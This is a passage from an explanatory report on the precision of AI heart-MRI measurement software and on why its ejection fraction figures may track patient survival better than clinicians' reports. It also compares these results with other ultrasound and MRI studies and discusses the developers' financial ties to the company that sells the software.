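| Ejection fraction | 6.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The software varied less on every line, though not every difference was statistically significant. The team made 15 comparisons between methods, and with that many, one or two could easily look significant by chance, so it tightened its p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033. For ejection fraction, the trabecular version met the threshold with a p-value of 0.0008. The rounded version narrowly missed it at 0.004, although the paper describes both as more precise than the clinician. The rounded version is the fairer comparison, because the clinician used the same convention. A near miss on such a strict threshold is still fairly good evidence, and the 2022 result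 points the same way, but the two findings are not independent because both tests used the same 109 people.

FDA (2024), a summary from the US medical regulator, reports a wider gap between the software and clinicians for 1CMR Pro. This is the heart MRI product of Mycardium AI, which holds the commercial licence to the group's software. In 110 adults scanned twice, ejection fraction varied between scans by 4.3% when measured by the product and 7.0% when measured by clinicians. The original repeat-scan collection also had 110 people, so this may be largely the same group, although 35% were women in the FDA summary and 31% in Bhuva's.

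### How large a change has to be before it counts

To judge whether a drop in ejection fraction between two scans is real, a doctor needs to know the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is how much repeated results for the same person vary. In the 2026 test, the SEM was 3.4 points of ejection fraction for the clinician, 2.6 for the software with rounded outlines and 2.7 for the software with trabecular outlines.

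Both scans contain this error. Variances add when errors are independent, so the difference between two scans has twice the variance of a single scan, and its standard deviation is √2 times the SEM. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of differences in an unchanged heart will be within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The smallest change that a doctor can distinguish from measurement error, with that level of confidence, is therefore:

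$$MDC = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times SEM$$

For the clinician, the margin of measurement error is 1.96 × 1.41 × 3.4, or 9.4 points. The paper gives margins for the software of 7.1 points with rounded outlines and 7.5 with trabecular ones. If a patient's ejection fraction falls from 62% to 54% during chemotherapy, the 8-point drop exceeds the software's margin but not the clinician's. A fall from 62% to 57% could be measurement error with either.

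The trabecular version has the lower coefficient of variation but the larger detectable change. This is possible because trabecular outlines give higher ejection fractions on average, and the same scatter in percentage points is a smaller share of a higher number. The detectable change, which is given in points, is more useful to a doctor following one patient.

The gain in precision also matters near the 35% ejection fraction threshold for a defibrillator. Suppose that repeated measurements of a patient's ejection fraction would average 38%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single measurement by the clinician would wrongly fall at 35% or lower about 19% of the time, and one by the software about 12% of the time. This assumes that measurements scatter as much in weak hearts as in healthy ones, and Bhuva found that precision did not depend on how weak the heart was.

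Greater precision could also make drug trials smaller. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the square of the scatter, and (2.7 ÷ 3.4)² is 0.63, which matches the 37% reduction that Joy and colleagues estimate for a trial with ejection fraction as its endpoint. Bhuva estimated that a trial relying on an expert reader would need 28 patients to detect a three-point change, so a 37% reduction would lower that to about 18. In 2022, Davies and colleagues estimated a 46% reduction.

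Joy and colleagues call such figures illustrative. The figures rest on the assumption that every hospital in the trial would have the same scatter as the test set, and they come from scans taken days apart. In a trial, scans are usually months apart, and patients' hearts change by different amounts in that time for reasons unrelated to the drug. Better outlining cannot remove that variation, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

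### Consistent is not the same as correct

The software produces exactly the same ejection fraction when given the same images twice, because nothing in its calculations is random. Clinicians' results vary when they measure the same images again. Bhuva had the expert outline one of each person's scans a second time, under a new code number, and the two sets of ejection fractions varied by 5.4%. The variation was 6.1% when the same expert measured two separate scans of each person, so most of it came from the expert and less from the heart or the scanner.

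Zero variation on identical images is weak evidence that the software is precise on repeat scans. Re-reading accounts for roughly (5.4 ÷ 6.1)², or 78%, of the variance in the expert's results. The remaining 22% corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 2.8%, which is roughly what an expert with no re-reading error would have achieved. The software's figure in 2026 was 4.5% to 4.7%, so it seems to have errors of its own that change when the slices move slightly. A test on identical images cannot detect these errors. The 2.8% estimate is shaky, because the 95% confidence interval for the re-reading figure runs from 3.9% to 6.9%. The 2019 network is simpler evidence, because it also gave identical answers for identical images, yet its results for repeat scans varied by 8.8%.

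Even perfect agreement between scans would not prove much by itself, because a program that reported 60% for every patient would have a coefficient of variation of zero. Joy and colleagues check for this problem with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in the results that comes from differences between people. A program that gave every patient the same result would score zero on it. For ejection fraction, the software scored 0.95 with either convention and the clinician scored 0.91, so the software's consistency did not come from giving everyone similar results.

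The intraclass correlation would still not reveal a constant error, and in 2022 the software differed consistently from the clinicians. On the repeat scans, the software measured the full ventricle as 12 ml smaller on average and the ejection fraction as 2 percentage points lower. Nobody knows which was more accurate. Part of the difference may come from the valve plane, which can cut off some of the channel to the aorta. The developers responded by calculating a separate normal range for the software, which is sensible for deciding whether a heart is healthy but doesn't address treatment thresholds. If a hospital switched from clinicians to software with that 2-point difference, some patients' measured ejection fractions would fall below 35% without any change in their hearts.

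In the accuracy test described in the FDA summary, the company compared the software's outlines on scans from 64 patients with those of three independent American readers. The software's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.90 against the readers', and the readers scored 0.89 against one another. This is useful evidence that the software did not simply learn the habits of one London group, but the test cannot detect errors that cardiologists in both countries make. Only 11 of the 64 patients were scanned on machines from makers other than Siemens, and the software performed worse on those scans.

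The comparison also used few human readers, three in the 2022 test and one in the 2026 test. The 2026 reader was probably Moon again, since the clinician's figure for ejection fraction and its confidence interval are identical to those of Bhuva's expert. The software's advantage could be larger or smaller in hospitals than in these tests. A follow-up scan often goes to a different clinician from the first, which adds variation that a single reader does not have. But a clinician in a hospital can open the earlier scan and outline the new one to match, which the test deliberately prevented.

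The scans were better than average because Bhuva excluded anyone who had an implanted heart device, a significantly irregular heartbeat during the scan or trouble holding their breath, then dropped 8 of 118 datasets for missing slices or poor quality. The software's precision could be worse than 4.7% on blurred or irregular scans, and so could a clinician's.

### Two conventions, two networks

Most heart software draws rounded outlines, because few hospitals have scans on which someone has traced the papillary muscles and trabeculae in detail. For the 2026 paper, one experienced radiologist drew trabecular outlines on the same 1,923 training scans, starting from a brightness threshold and refining them by hand. The team first trained a network on these outlines the same way it had trained the rounded one, but the results were not as good as it wanted. It got better results by running the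 rounded network first to find the ventricle, cutting out a box around it, and giving the trabecular network only that box. Any mistake by the rounded network therefore carries over to the trabecular one.

Joy and colleagues had expected rounded outlines to be more repeatable, because a smooth curve leaves less room for variation than a dozen small structures. As the table above shows, rounded outlines were more repeatable for the two volumes but not for ejection fraction, where the difference between 4.7% and 4.5% could easily be chance. The trabeculae are so fine that a single pixel can contain both muscle and blood. The resulting errors would affect both the full and empty volumes and partly cancel in the ratio.

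Hospitals therefore have little reason to prefer either convention for its precision, but using one consistently matters. If a hospital switched from trabecular to rounded software between two scans, a healthy patient would appear to have lost about 4 points, which is more than half of the smallest change the software can detect.

### Who owns the software

UCL has licensed the models and the training outlines exclusively to Mycardium.AI. Moon, Charlotte Manisty, Mark Westwood and others founded the company in 2022, according to *MyCardium AI*, a page by UCLB, the university's commercial arm. They used a scheme that gives new companies a royalty-free licence in return for a fixed share of their equity, so UCL stands to gain if the company does well.

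Davies, Moon, Manisty, Hunain Shiwani and Thomas Treibel, who co-wrote the 2026 precision paper, declared that they own shares in the company. Davies also declared a consulting or advisory role, and Joy is a consultant for the company. The November survival study's lead and senior authors therefore both have financial ties to the company, which sells the technology. So does Moon, who corrected the training outlines and was the expert in the repeat-scan tests. There is little reason to suspect his readings for Bhuva, because they appeared three years before the company existed and he made them without knowing which scans were pairs.

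Hardian Health, the consultancy that handles the company's dealings with regulators, lists four registered Mycardium products on its page *Mycardium AI Limited*. Two, 1CMR Lite and 1CMR Pro, are for heart MRI. The other two are the British and American versions of EchoConfidence. According to Innolitics' *EchoConfidence (USA)*, the software displays heart ultrasound images and helps the user measure them and write a report. Mycardium also analyses scans for drug companies and the firms that run their trials. These customers would be the first to benefit from smaller trials.

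The trabecular model is not open-source, which makes independent checks harder. Outside academics who want to try the software on their own patients have to send the scans to Bhuva's team, which has agreed to run it for research purposes only. The team has made the repeat scans available to other researchers, so they can test rival programs on the same people.

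## Why the AI figure may have tracked survival more closely

The repeat scans suggest an explanation for the survival result, and Joy's comments about precision rely on this explanation. Random error weakens the link between a measurement and a later outcome. The software's ejection fractions contain less random error than clinicians', so they should be more strongly linked to death, even if they are no closer to the true value on average.

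The principle is well established, and the repeat scans support the claim about the software. But the difference in precision between the software and the expert in those scans would account for only about a tenth of the software's lead before adjustment for age and sex. Routine reports are probably less precise than the expert's measurements, which could explain more of the lead. Treatment after the scans could also explain some of it.

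### How random error weakens a link

Among patients whom a clinician measures at 35%, some have a true ejection fraction of 35%, some are at 38% and got a low reading, and some are at 32% and got a high one. Hearts at 38% are more common than hearts at 32%, so more of these patients were measured too low than too high. The group's true average is therefore above 35%, and its members die less often than patients who are truly at 35%. The opposite happens among patients with unusually high readings, so the difference in risk between patients with low and high readings is smaller than the difference between patients with truly weak and strong hearts.

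Statisticians call this regression dilution. Its size depends on the measurement's reliability, which is the true variance between patients divided by the total variance, including error:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{true}}{\sigma^2_{true} + \sigma^2_{error}} \qquad \beta_{observed} = \rho \times \beta_{true}$$

Here *β* is the slope that relates the measurement to the outcome. *Reflection on modern methods* gives this result for straight-line models, and Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* that it holds approximately for Cox models. Berglund (2012) explains in *Regression dilution bias* how to estimate reliability from the intraclass correlation of repeated measurements. In the repeat-scan test, this correlation was 0.91 for the clinician and 0.95 for the software.

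Dilution is small when reliabilities are that high. Among the Pittsburgh patients in the 2026 precision paper, Joy and colleagues found a slope of −0.034 per point of ejection fraction with rounded outlines, so a ten-point drop was associated with a 40% higher risk of death or admission with heart failure. If the software's reliability was 0.95, an error-free measurement would have shown a 43% higher risk, and one as reliable as the clinician's would have shown a 38% higher risk.

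Dilution is much more serious for some blood tests. Rutter's team found a reliability of 0.29 for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in UK Biobank volunteers tested several years apart. A study that measured the protein once would find less than a third of the true slope. Heart MRI measurements were also among the least repeatable in UK Biobank, but the volunteers' two scans were typically 27 months apart, long enough for their hearts to change. Such changes cannot give either figure an advantage in the survival study, because the software and the clinicians measured the same scan.

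### A rough estimate from the repeat scans

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give a formula for the effect of error on the C-index when the outcome is yes or no:

$$C = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_0^2}}\right)$$

The top of the fraction is the difference in average measurement between people who had the outcome and people who did not, taken as positive. The bottom combines the spreads of the two groups. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Random error widens both spreads without changing the averages, which multiplies the fraction by roughly the square root of the reliability.

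The study's team has not published an estimate of this kind, but anyone can make a rough one. Starting from the software's C-index of 0.669 and swapping its reliability for the clinician's gives:

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{0.91}{0.95}} \times \Phi^{-1}(0.669)\right) = \Phi(0.979 \times 0.437) \approx 0.666$$

The clinicians' actual C-index was 0.637. Based on the repeat scans, the AI's lead should therefore have been about 0.003, but it was 0.033. Even a measurement with no random error would have reached only about 0.673.

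The estimate assumes that risk changes with ejection fraction in a nearly straight line, that the measurements follow bell curves, and that the patients varied as much as the people in the repeat-scan test. None of these assumptions is exactly right. The published statistics suggest that the team modelled risk as a curve, and hospital patients probably vary more than a test group in which more than a quarter were healthy volunteers. More variation would raise both reliabilities and make the predicted lead even smaller. The assumptions could change the estimate somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

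The same method can show how imprecise the clinicians' figures would have to be. The repeat-scan results imply that true ejection fractions in that group had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Keeping that spread, and the software's C-index of 0.669, gives these values:

| Typical error in clinicians' figure | Reliability | Expected C-index |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points (the expert in the repeat-scan test) | 0.91 | 0.666 |
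| 5 points | 0.83 | 0.658 |
| 7 points | 0.71 | 0.647 |
| 9 points | 0.60 | 0.636 |

Random error alone would explain the AI figure's whole lead only if routine reports were typically off by almost 9 points, more than two and a half times the expert's error.

The result after adjustment for age and sex is much easier to explain. If ejection fraction is unrelated to age and sex within each outcome group, the squares of their contributions add up on the bell-curve scale. The software's adjusted C-index of 0.781 corresponds to 0.776 on that scale, and its ejection fraction contributes 0.437, so the squared contribution of age and sex is 0.776² − 0.437², or about 0.41. Subtracting that from the square of the clinicians' adjusted result implies a reliability of about 0.85 for their ejection fraction, equivalent to an error of 4.7 points.

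An error of 4.7 points would give the clinicians' figure an unadjusted C-index of about 0.660, which accounts for less than a third of the software's raw lead. Most of the rest disappears when the model includes age and sex. Purely random error would not produce that pattern, because it is unrelated to a patient's age or sex, so the two figures probably also differ in how closely they follow age or sex.

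### Routine reports are a weaker comparator than an expert

An error of 4.7 points is believable for routine reports. In Bhuva's 2019 test, the trainees' results varied by an amount that corresponds to a typical error of about 4.6 points. The clinician in the repeat-scan test had 20 years' experience of heart MRI and worked under research conditions, whereas many readers wrote the reports in the survival study, in Pittsburgh and, according to Yesil, at nine British hospitals.

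Using many readers adds error that a test of one reader cannot detect. If every clinician read four points too low, the patients would stay in the same order and the C-index would not change. But if only some clinicians did, a patient's position would depend partly on who read the scan, and the consistent habits of individual readers would act as random error across the whole group.

*Cardiovascular magnetic resonance reference ranges for the heart and aorta in Chinese* illustrates how such habits arise. It compared researchers' measurements of 180 healthy people's hearts with the same people's clinical reports, which about six cardiology fellows and radiographers had produced. The clinical reports gave smaller ventricles but almost the same stroke volume, so their ejection fractions must have been higher on average.

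Training can reduce these differences. In *Improved reproducibility of LV volumetry and infarct size measurement*, four inexperienced readers measured ejection fraction an average of 5.6% lower than two experts, with a standard deviation of 8.1%. After the readers learned a standard protocol, the difference fell to 2.0% and the standard deviation to 6.5%. These are probably percentages of the experts' value, since the study reports volumes that way. If so, for a heart with an ejection fraction of 50%, the standard deviation before training would be about 4 points. The study had only ten patients before training and ten after, but it gives little support to the idea that hospital specialists are typically wrong by 9 points.

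Rounding matters less than one might expect. If clinicians reported ejection fraction to the nearest 5%, that would add an error of about 1.4 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the expert's 3.4 points, 1.4 points for rounding and an assumed 3 points for differences between readers come to:

$$\sqrt{3.4^2 + 1.4^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.7$$

Estimating ejection fraction by eye instead of outlining the heart would add more variation to the clinicians' measurements. Neither Yesil nor O'Sullivan says how often the clinicians did this or whether they rounded their results.

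The comparison with routine reports still matters to patients, because doctors choose treatments using those reports and not an expert's research measurements. But the choice of comparison affects what the result shows about software. If much of the clinicians' error comes from differences in readers' habits, a hospital could reduce it by agreeing on a protocol. The team could estimate how much by asking experts to remeasure a random sample of the scans without seeing the original reports, then comparing the AI, routine and expert figures with survival.

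### Treatment could have weakened the clinicians' figure

Doctors acted on the clinicians' figures and never saw the software's, so a clinician's reading could determine who received a defibrillator. If the treatment worked, patients with low readings lived longer than they otherwise would have, and the clinicians' figure predicted deaths less well. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* calls treatment that starts between the measurement and the outcome "treatment drop-in".

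Successful treatment weakens the link between each figure and survival, because the two figures usually agree. It weakens the link more for the clinicians' figure because of the patients for whom the two figures differ. For example, suppose 200 patients have the same true ejection fraction, close to a treatment threshold, and 20% would die within five years without treatment and 15% with it. By chance, the clinician measures half of them below the threshold and treats them. Of those 100 patients, 15 die, compared with 20 of the 100 whom the clinician measured above it. Among these 200 patients, a lower reading from the clinician goes with better survival.

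The software also measures half of the 200 patients below the threshold, but its errors are unrelated to the clinician's. Each half therefore contains about 50 treated patients, and 17 or 18 patients die in each half. The software's figure has not become misleading in the way the clinician's has, even if it is no more precise.

Treatment could in principle explain all of the software's lead after adjustment for age and sex, which was 0.004. Suppose that clinicians' figures are typically wrong by 5 points, that they put 14% of patients at 40% or below, and that all of those patients and nobody else get a new treatment. Given the Pittsburgh slope, a treatment that cut the risk of death by a quarter would widen the software's lead by about 0.006 before adjustment and 0.002 after it. A treatment that halved the risk would widen the lead by about 0.019 before adjustment and 0.008 after it.

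In practice the effect was probably smaller, because treatment did not depend only on the clinician's MRI figure. Many patients would already have been taking heart failure drugs when they had the scan. Doctors also consider symptoms and ultrasound results, and they prescribe some of the same drugs to patients above the threshold. The MRI figure still affected treatment, particularly the use of defibrillators, which depends heavily on the 35% threshold.

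The team's model with both ejection fractions may already contain a useful clue. If random error is the whole explanation, a lower clinicians' figure should still go with a higher risk of death after adjusting for the software's figure, because two measurements of a heart contain more information than one. If treatment had a strong effect, a lower clinicians' figure could instead go with a lower risk. Yesil reports that adding the clinicians' figure improved the fit slightly, but not whether a lower figure went with higher or lower risk.

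A simple further test would include only patients whose two figures fell on the same side of every treatment threshold. Doctors would probably have treated these patients the same way with either figure. If the AI figure still tracked survival more closely in this group, differences in treatment would be a less likely cause. Its advantage would shrink somewhat even if treatment played no part, because the test leaves out many of the largest disagreements between the two figures.

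A fuller analysis would need records of the drugs and devices that patients received after the scan. Simply adding treatment to the survival model is not enough, because doctors tend to treat people whose health is getting worse, and worsening health also predicts death. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* describes an alternative that gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition, so that treated and untreated patients become more alike. The aim is to estimate each patient's risk if the treatment did not exist, which *Prediction meets causal inference* calls a "hypothetical" strategy. The method works only if the records include the main reasons for treatment. Neither O'Sullivan nor Yesil mentions any analysis of treatment.

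### Confounding and what else the software may detect

Yesil and International Business Times mention adjustment only for age and sex. Kidney disease, diabetes, smoking and scarring of the heart muscle all affect survival, and some are also related to ejection fraction. This is confounding, in which a third factor produces part of the link between a measurement and an outcome. It is less of a problem here than in most studies because both figures describe the same patients. A smoker's risk is the same whichever figure the researchers use, so smoking can make the software's figure look better only if smoking is related to the difference between the two figures.

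Irregular heart rhythms might meet that condition. Both irregular rhythms and difficulty holding one's breath blur the images, and both are more common in older and sicker people. If the software tends to measure blurred hearts as weaker than they are, this error would help it predict death even though it made the measurements less accurate. Luijken and colleagues show that error can raise the C-index as well as lower it when it differs between people who have the outcome and people who do not. This explanation would also fit the shrinking of the software's lead after adjustment for age, although nobody has shown that the software makes this mistake. Adding heart rhythm and image quality to the survival model would test the idea.

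Clinicians usually know why a patient is having a scan, and one who expects a weak heart may settle on a lower figure. This error would strengthen the link between clinicians' figures and death, so it cannot explain why the software's figures tracked survival more closely.

Differences between hospitals could also confound the comparison. If one hospital treats sicker patients and also tends to report high ejection fractions, pooling its results with other hospitals' weakens the link between clinicians' measurements and death. A stratified Cox model, which compares patients only with others at the same hospital, would remove this problem.

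Counting deaths from any cause does not obviously favour the software either. Both figures are compared against the same deaths from cancer and accidents, which probably makes any real difference between them look smaller. Looking at heart deaths separately could still help explain the software's lead, which should be larger for those deaths if the software measures the heart better, but could be just as large for other deaths if it is picking up general frailty. This would require deciding what each patient died of, and death certificates are often unreliable about that.

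### Overlap with the training scans and the developers' role

Some of the London hospitals in the study may also have supplied scans for training the software. Joy and colleagues do not name the 13 training institutions, although they describe the Pittsburgh patients as external. Even if all 1,923 training patients had been in the London group, they would have made up only 7% of it. The network learned from heart outlines, not survival data, so it could not have memorised who survived. Overlap could still have helped it to outline hearts more accurately on scanners used in its training than on others.

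Separate results for Pittsburgh would help to settle this, but Yesil gives only the combined figures. If patients there died at the same rate as in the whole study, about 160 would have died. An advantage of the same size would then produce an AIC gap of about 7.5, above the team's earlier threshold of 4. That would be modest evidence from one hospital, but from outside the network's training set.

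The researchers' financial ties to the software company are a reason to look at choices made before the analysis, such as the outlining convention. In the earlier Pittsburgh analysis, Joy and colleagues obtained a C-index of 0.657 for ejection fraction with rounded outlines and 0.649 with trabecular ones, although the two versions were equally reliable on repeat scans. The 0.008 difference is twice the software's adjusted lead over clinicians in the new study. There is no sign that the team tried both conventions and reported the better one. A dated analysis plan naming the convention and software version in advance would rule that out.

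## Other studies that compared heart measurements against patient outcomes

Much of the AI measurement's advantage may come from imprecision in routine reports. If so, software should also do better than busy readers in other hospitals, but only slightly better than a specialist who takes time over each scan. Other groups have made comparisons that help test this, mostly with ultrasound and all with far fewer patients than the November study.

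### Ultrasound studies

*Association of echocardiographic findings with mortality* (Merin, Gvili Perelman and colleagues, 2026) used a design similar to that of the November study. The researchers ran a commercial program, Us2.ai, on heart ultrasounds from 889 consecutive hospital patients scanned in Tel Aviv in January 2020, and compared its measurements with the clinicians'. The analysis included 731 patients, of whom 95 died within a year. The clinicians were experts, but they had estimated ejection fraction by eye, in steps of 5%.

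Ejection fraction alone gave an AUC of 0.61 when the software measured it and 0.58 when the clinicians did (p = 0.29). Models that also used the thickness of the ventricle's back wall and the speed of blood flowing into the ventricle had similar AUCs, 0.67 with the software's measurements and 0.66 with the clinicians'.

In those models, the clinicians' ejection fraction was more useful than the software's for predicting death. A clinician's reading of 45% or less was associated with double the odds of death. The same reading from the software was associated with odds about a quarter higher, with a confidence interval that easily included no effect. The software's readings were almost 6 points higher on average, so the 45% cutoff selected a different group of patients. Merin and colleagues also note that clinicians often give a lower ejection fraction when they know the patient has had a recent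 heart attack, which could strengthen the link between their readings and death.

The AI model scored higher than the model based on clinicians' measurements, at 0.73 against 0.66 (p = 0.048), only when the team added strain, the percentage by which the heart muscle shortens as it contracts. Software calculates strain by following speckles in the image from frame to frame. The clinicians had not measured strain, so the AI model used more measurements than theirs. The researchers also chose the variables and cut-offs using the same patients whose deaths the models predicted, which tends to make a model look better than it would on new patients.

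In *Feasibility, accuracy and prognostic value of fully automated speckle tracking*, Nagata, Kitano and colleagues (2025) used one program to measure both strain and ejection fraction in 422 Japanese patients. Earlier studies had usually compared strain measured by software with ejection fraction traced by hand, and the team suspected that this unfair comparison partly explained strain's reputation for predicting outcomes better. Of the 422 patients, 63 died of heart disease, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or went into hospital with heart failure. A model with age, symptoms and other illnesses had a C-index of 0.736. Adding ejection fraction raised it to 0.764, adding strain raised it to 0.770, and adding both raised it to 0.768. None of these gains was statistically significant.

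The same patients also had careful manual tracings, made by people who had not seen the software's results. The automated ejection fraction had a significantly higher AUC than the manual one, and adding the manual figure to the automated one did not improve the survival model. But the hazard ratios were nearly identical, at 0.96 per point of ejection fraction for the software and 0.97 for the manual tracings. After adjustment for age, symptoms and other illnesses, both were 0.97.

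*Human versus Artificial Intelligence-Based Echocardiographic Analysis as a Predictor of Outcomes* (2022), an earlier study by an international team, favoured AI more clearly. It covered COVID-19 patients from 13 hospitals. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *New research shows superiority of Ultromics' AI in predicting cardiac-related death* gives the number of patients as 870 and the outcome as death from any cause, although its headline refers to cardiac-related death. Each ten-point drop in the software's ejection fraction was associated with about 30% higher odds of death. The expert readers' figure had no statistically significant link with death, and a direct comparison favoured the software (p = 0.005).

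That trade report draws on an announcement by Ultromics, which makes the software. The study's lead author, Asch (2021), disclosed research grants from Ultromics and other firms, and a role on Ultromics' scientific advisory board, in a conference talk on the study, *Human vs AI-Based Echocardiography Analysis as Predictor of mortality*.

Another COVID-19 study shows that such results can depend on the choice of statistical model. In *Automated analysis of limited echocardiograms*, 103 patients died within 30 days. In a logistic regression, which uses only whether a patient died, the automated ejection fraction was significantly linked with death (p = 0.025) and the clinicians' was not (p = 0.286). In a Cox model, which also uses the timing of deaths, both were significantly linked with death (p = 0.017 and p = 0.019, respectively).

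### MRI studies

The earlier MRI comparisons found no advantage for AI. *Fully Automated Cardiac Assessment for Diagnostic and Prognostic Stratification Following Myocardial Infarction* (Schuster, Lange and colleagues, 2020) used 1,017 scans from two trials of heart attack treatment. Most patients had been scanned within four days of the attack. Over the next year, 71 patients died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure. An experienced reader in a central laboratory spent about 12 minutes outlining each heart, without knowing how the patient had fared. In predicting these events, the reader's ejection fraction measurements had an AUC of 0.69 and the software's had an AUC of 0.67 (p = 0.11).

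Schuster's team then corrected the software's outlines by hand wherever they looked wrong, which was in 63% of patients. This brought the software's ejection fractions closer to the reader's. Before correction, 95% of the differences lay between −9 and +14 points, and afterwards between −7 and +9. Correction changed some patients' figures substantially, but it didn't make the group's outcomes noticeably easier to predict, as the AUC rose only from 0.67 to 0.68 (p = 0.49).

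*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fully Automated CMR Function Quantification for Optimized Risk Stratification* also reports that automated and manual ejection fraction predicted cardiovascular death similarly well, in about 140 patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. The hazard ratio per point was 0.967 for automated ejection fraction and 0.970 for manual. Only 17 patients died of cardiovascular causes, so the study could have detected only a very large difference between the two methods.

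In a much larger study from Sheffield, *Validation of Artificial Intelligence Cardiac MRI Measurements* (2022), Alabed, Alandejani and colleagues applied their own software to MRI scans of 3,487 patients with suspected pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). During an average follow-up of 3.8 years, 1,604 of the patients died, and nearly all the automated measurements predicted death. The team could not fairly compare these with the manual measurements, because the software counted the trabeculae as blood and the person outlining the hearts counted them as muscle.

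The Sheffield team did have a rare check on accuracy, because 178 patients had a catheter test on the same day as their MRI, and that test measures blood flow without any outlining. The software's stroke volumes correlated with the catheter's at 0.74, and the manual ones at 0.68 (p = 0.03). The software and manual measurements did about equally well against a separate MRI measurement of flow in the aorta. Both gave average stroke volumes 12 or 13 ml above the catheter's, which the correlations do not reflect. When the team scanned 46 people twice, the software's measurements were no more repeatable than the manual ones.

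### Why the results differ

The table sets out four of the direct comparisons:

| Study | Scan | Patients | Human measurement | Ejection fraction result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | MRI | 1,017 | One experienced reader, 12 minutes a scan | Human ahead by 0.02 (p = 0.11) |
| COVID-19 study, 2022 | Ultrasound | 870 | Several expert readers | AI ahead (p = 0.005) |
| Nagata and colleagues | Ultrasound | 422 | Manual tracing for research | AI ahead on AUC, similar hazard ratios |
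| Merin and colleagues | Ultrasound | 731 | Estimates by eye in 5% steps | AI ahead by 0.03 (p = 0.29) |

The difference in sample size is enough to explain why the Tel Aviv and November results seem to differ. The AI's lead of 0.03 in Tel Aviv is almost the same as its unadjusted lead in November, but with only 95 deaths in Tel Aviv, it could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a lead of about 0.03 for the clinicians to a lead of about 0.09 for the software. A lead of 0.03 for the software would have needed roughly 330 deaths to reach statistical significance.

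Schuster's heart attack study is harder to reconcile with the November study. The same calculation gives an interval from about 0.045 in the reader's favour to 0.005 in the software's, which excludes a software lead as large as the one in November. Both studies used MRI, so the type of scan cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is the human readers the software was compared with. Based on the repeat scans, software should beat a careful expert by only about 0.003, which is within Schuster's interval. The central laboratory's readings also probably did not guide treatment, whereas the clinicians' reports in the November study did.

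But Schuster's team also used different software, from Neosoft, and scanned patients only days after a heart attack. Either difference could have reduced the AI's performance. Nagata's result fits the comparator explanation less well, because the software had the higher AUC even when compared with careful tracings. Ultrasound images are often less clear than MRI, so software may have a greater advantage in measuring them more consistently than a person, but 63 events are too few to be confident about this.

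Two of the ultrasound studies also excluded patients whose scans the software could not handle, although a hospital would still have to measure those patients' hearts. Merin's team excluded 73 patients because the automated analysis was incomplete, and Nagata's team excluded 13.

### Agreement in individual patients

Software and clinicians can disagree widely about one patient even where they predict outcomes equally well for a group. *Reproducibility of Echocardiographic Measurements of Left Ventricular Systolic Function* (Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 ultrasound studies covering nearly 18,000 participants. Davies, the senior author of the November study, was one of the reviewers. For ordinary two-dimensional ultrasound, the limits of agreement, which should contain 95% of the differences between AI and clinician, ran from −13.4 to +12.7 points of ejection fraction.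 If a clinician measures 40%, the software's figure could be from about 27% to 53%, which covers all three of NICE's heart failure classes.

AI and clinicians disagreed by about 5 points on average, and three-dimensional ultrasound did not reduce the difference. Part of this disagreement comes from the clinicians' own error. In the review, the intraclass correlation was 0.83 for ejection fractions from different clinicians and 0.88 for repeat readings by the same clinician. Only one study reported the figure for AI, which was 0.92. Roberts and colleagues point out that when the AI and a clinician disagree, there is no true value to show which is wrong.

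In Tel Aviv, the software moved 54% of the patients in the clinicians' mildly reduced class to the normal class, and 22% of those in the reduced class to a higher one. Many of these patients could have received different treatment based on the software's measurements, although the two sets of measurements predicted death about equally well.

### Alternatives to ejection fraction

Automation also makes it cheap to calculate other numbers from the same outlines. One is myocardial contraction fraction, which compares the blood pumped out with the volume of the heart muscle instead of the volume of the full chamber:

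$$MCF = \frac{\text{stroke volume}}{\text{volume of heart muscle}}$$

A heart that pumps 94 ml with 100 ml of muscle has a contraction fraction of 0.94, the average for healthy men. If its walls thicken to 160 ml and its chamber shrinks to 110 ml, it might pump out 77 ml. Its ejection fraction would then be 70%, which looks healthy, but its contraction fraction would be only 0.48.

*Reappraising cardiac function with myocardial contraction fraction* (Castelletti, Maestrini and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in patients. Those with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, had an average ejection fraction of 76% and an average contraction fraction of 0.72. Among UK Biobank volunteers, contraction fraction fell as high blood pressure worsened, while ejection fraction rose. However, the normal range of contraction fraction for men starts at 0.68, so many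 men with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy would still count as normal.

The team also compared how well the two measures predicted outcomes in 1,277 consecutive patients. Contraction fraction had a chi-squared of 198 and ejection fraction had 151, a significant difference. The same AI made both measurements, so the gain came from the choice of measure, not from replacing a clinician. The gap of 47 is large for a group this size, given that the November study's gap between AI and clinicians was 161 with more than twenty times as many patients. The 1,277 patients may well be the Pittsburgh group from the November study, which had 1,276 people. Moon and Treibel, who own shares in Mycardium, co-wrote the paper.

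Contraction fraction is probably less repeatable than ejection fraction, though it could still be a better predictor of patient outcomes. In the group's repeat scans, the software's measurements of stroke volume varied by 7.1% and those of muscle mass by 3.8%. If those errors are independent, contraction fraction would vary by about 8%, compared with 4.7% for ejection fraction.

A simpler option is long-axis shortening, the distance the mitral valve ring moves towards the tip of the heart in each beat. *Fully automated deep learning MAPSE* presents software that measures this distance on ultrasound, and describes emerging evidence that it predicts outcomes about as well as ejection fraction or strain. Only the valve ring has to be visible, so the method can work on images too poor for outlining the chamber. MRI software that already marks the valve to find its plane could calculate the shortening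 with little extra work. But because the ring moves only about a centimetre, an error of one millimetre would change the result by about a tenth.

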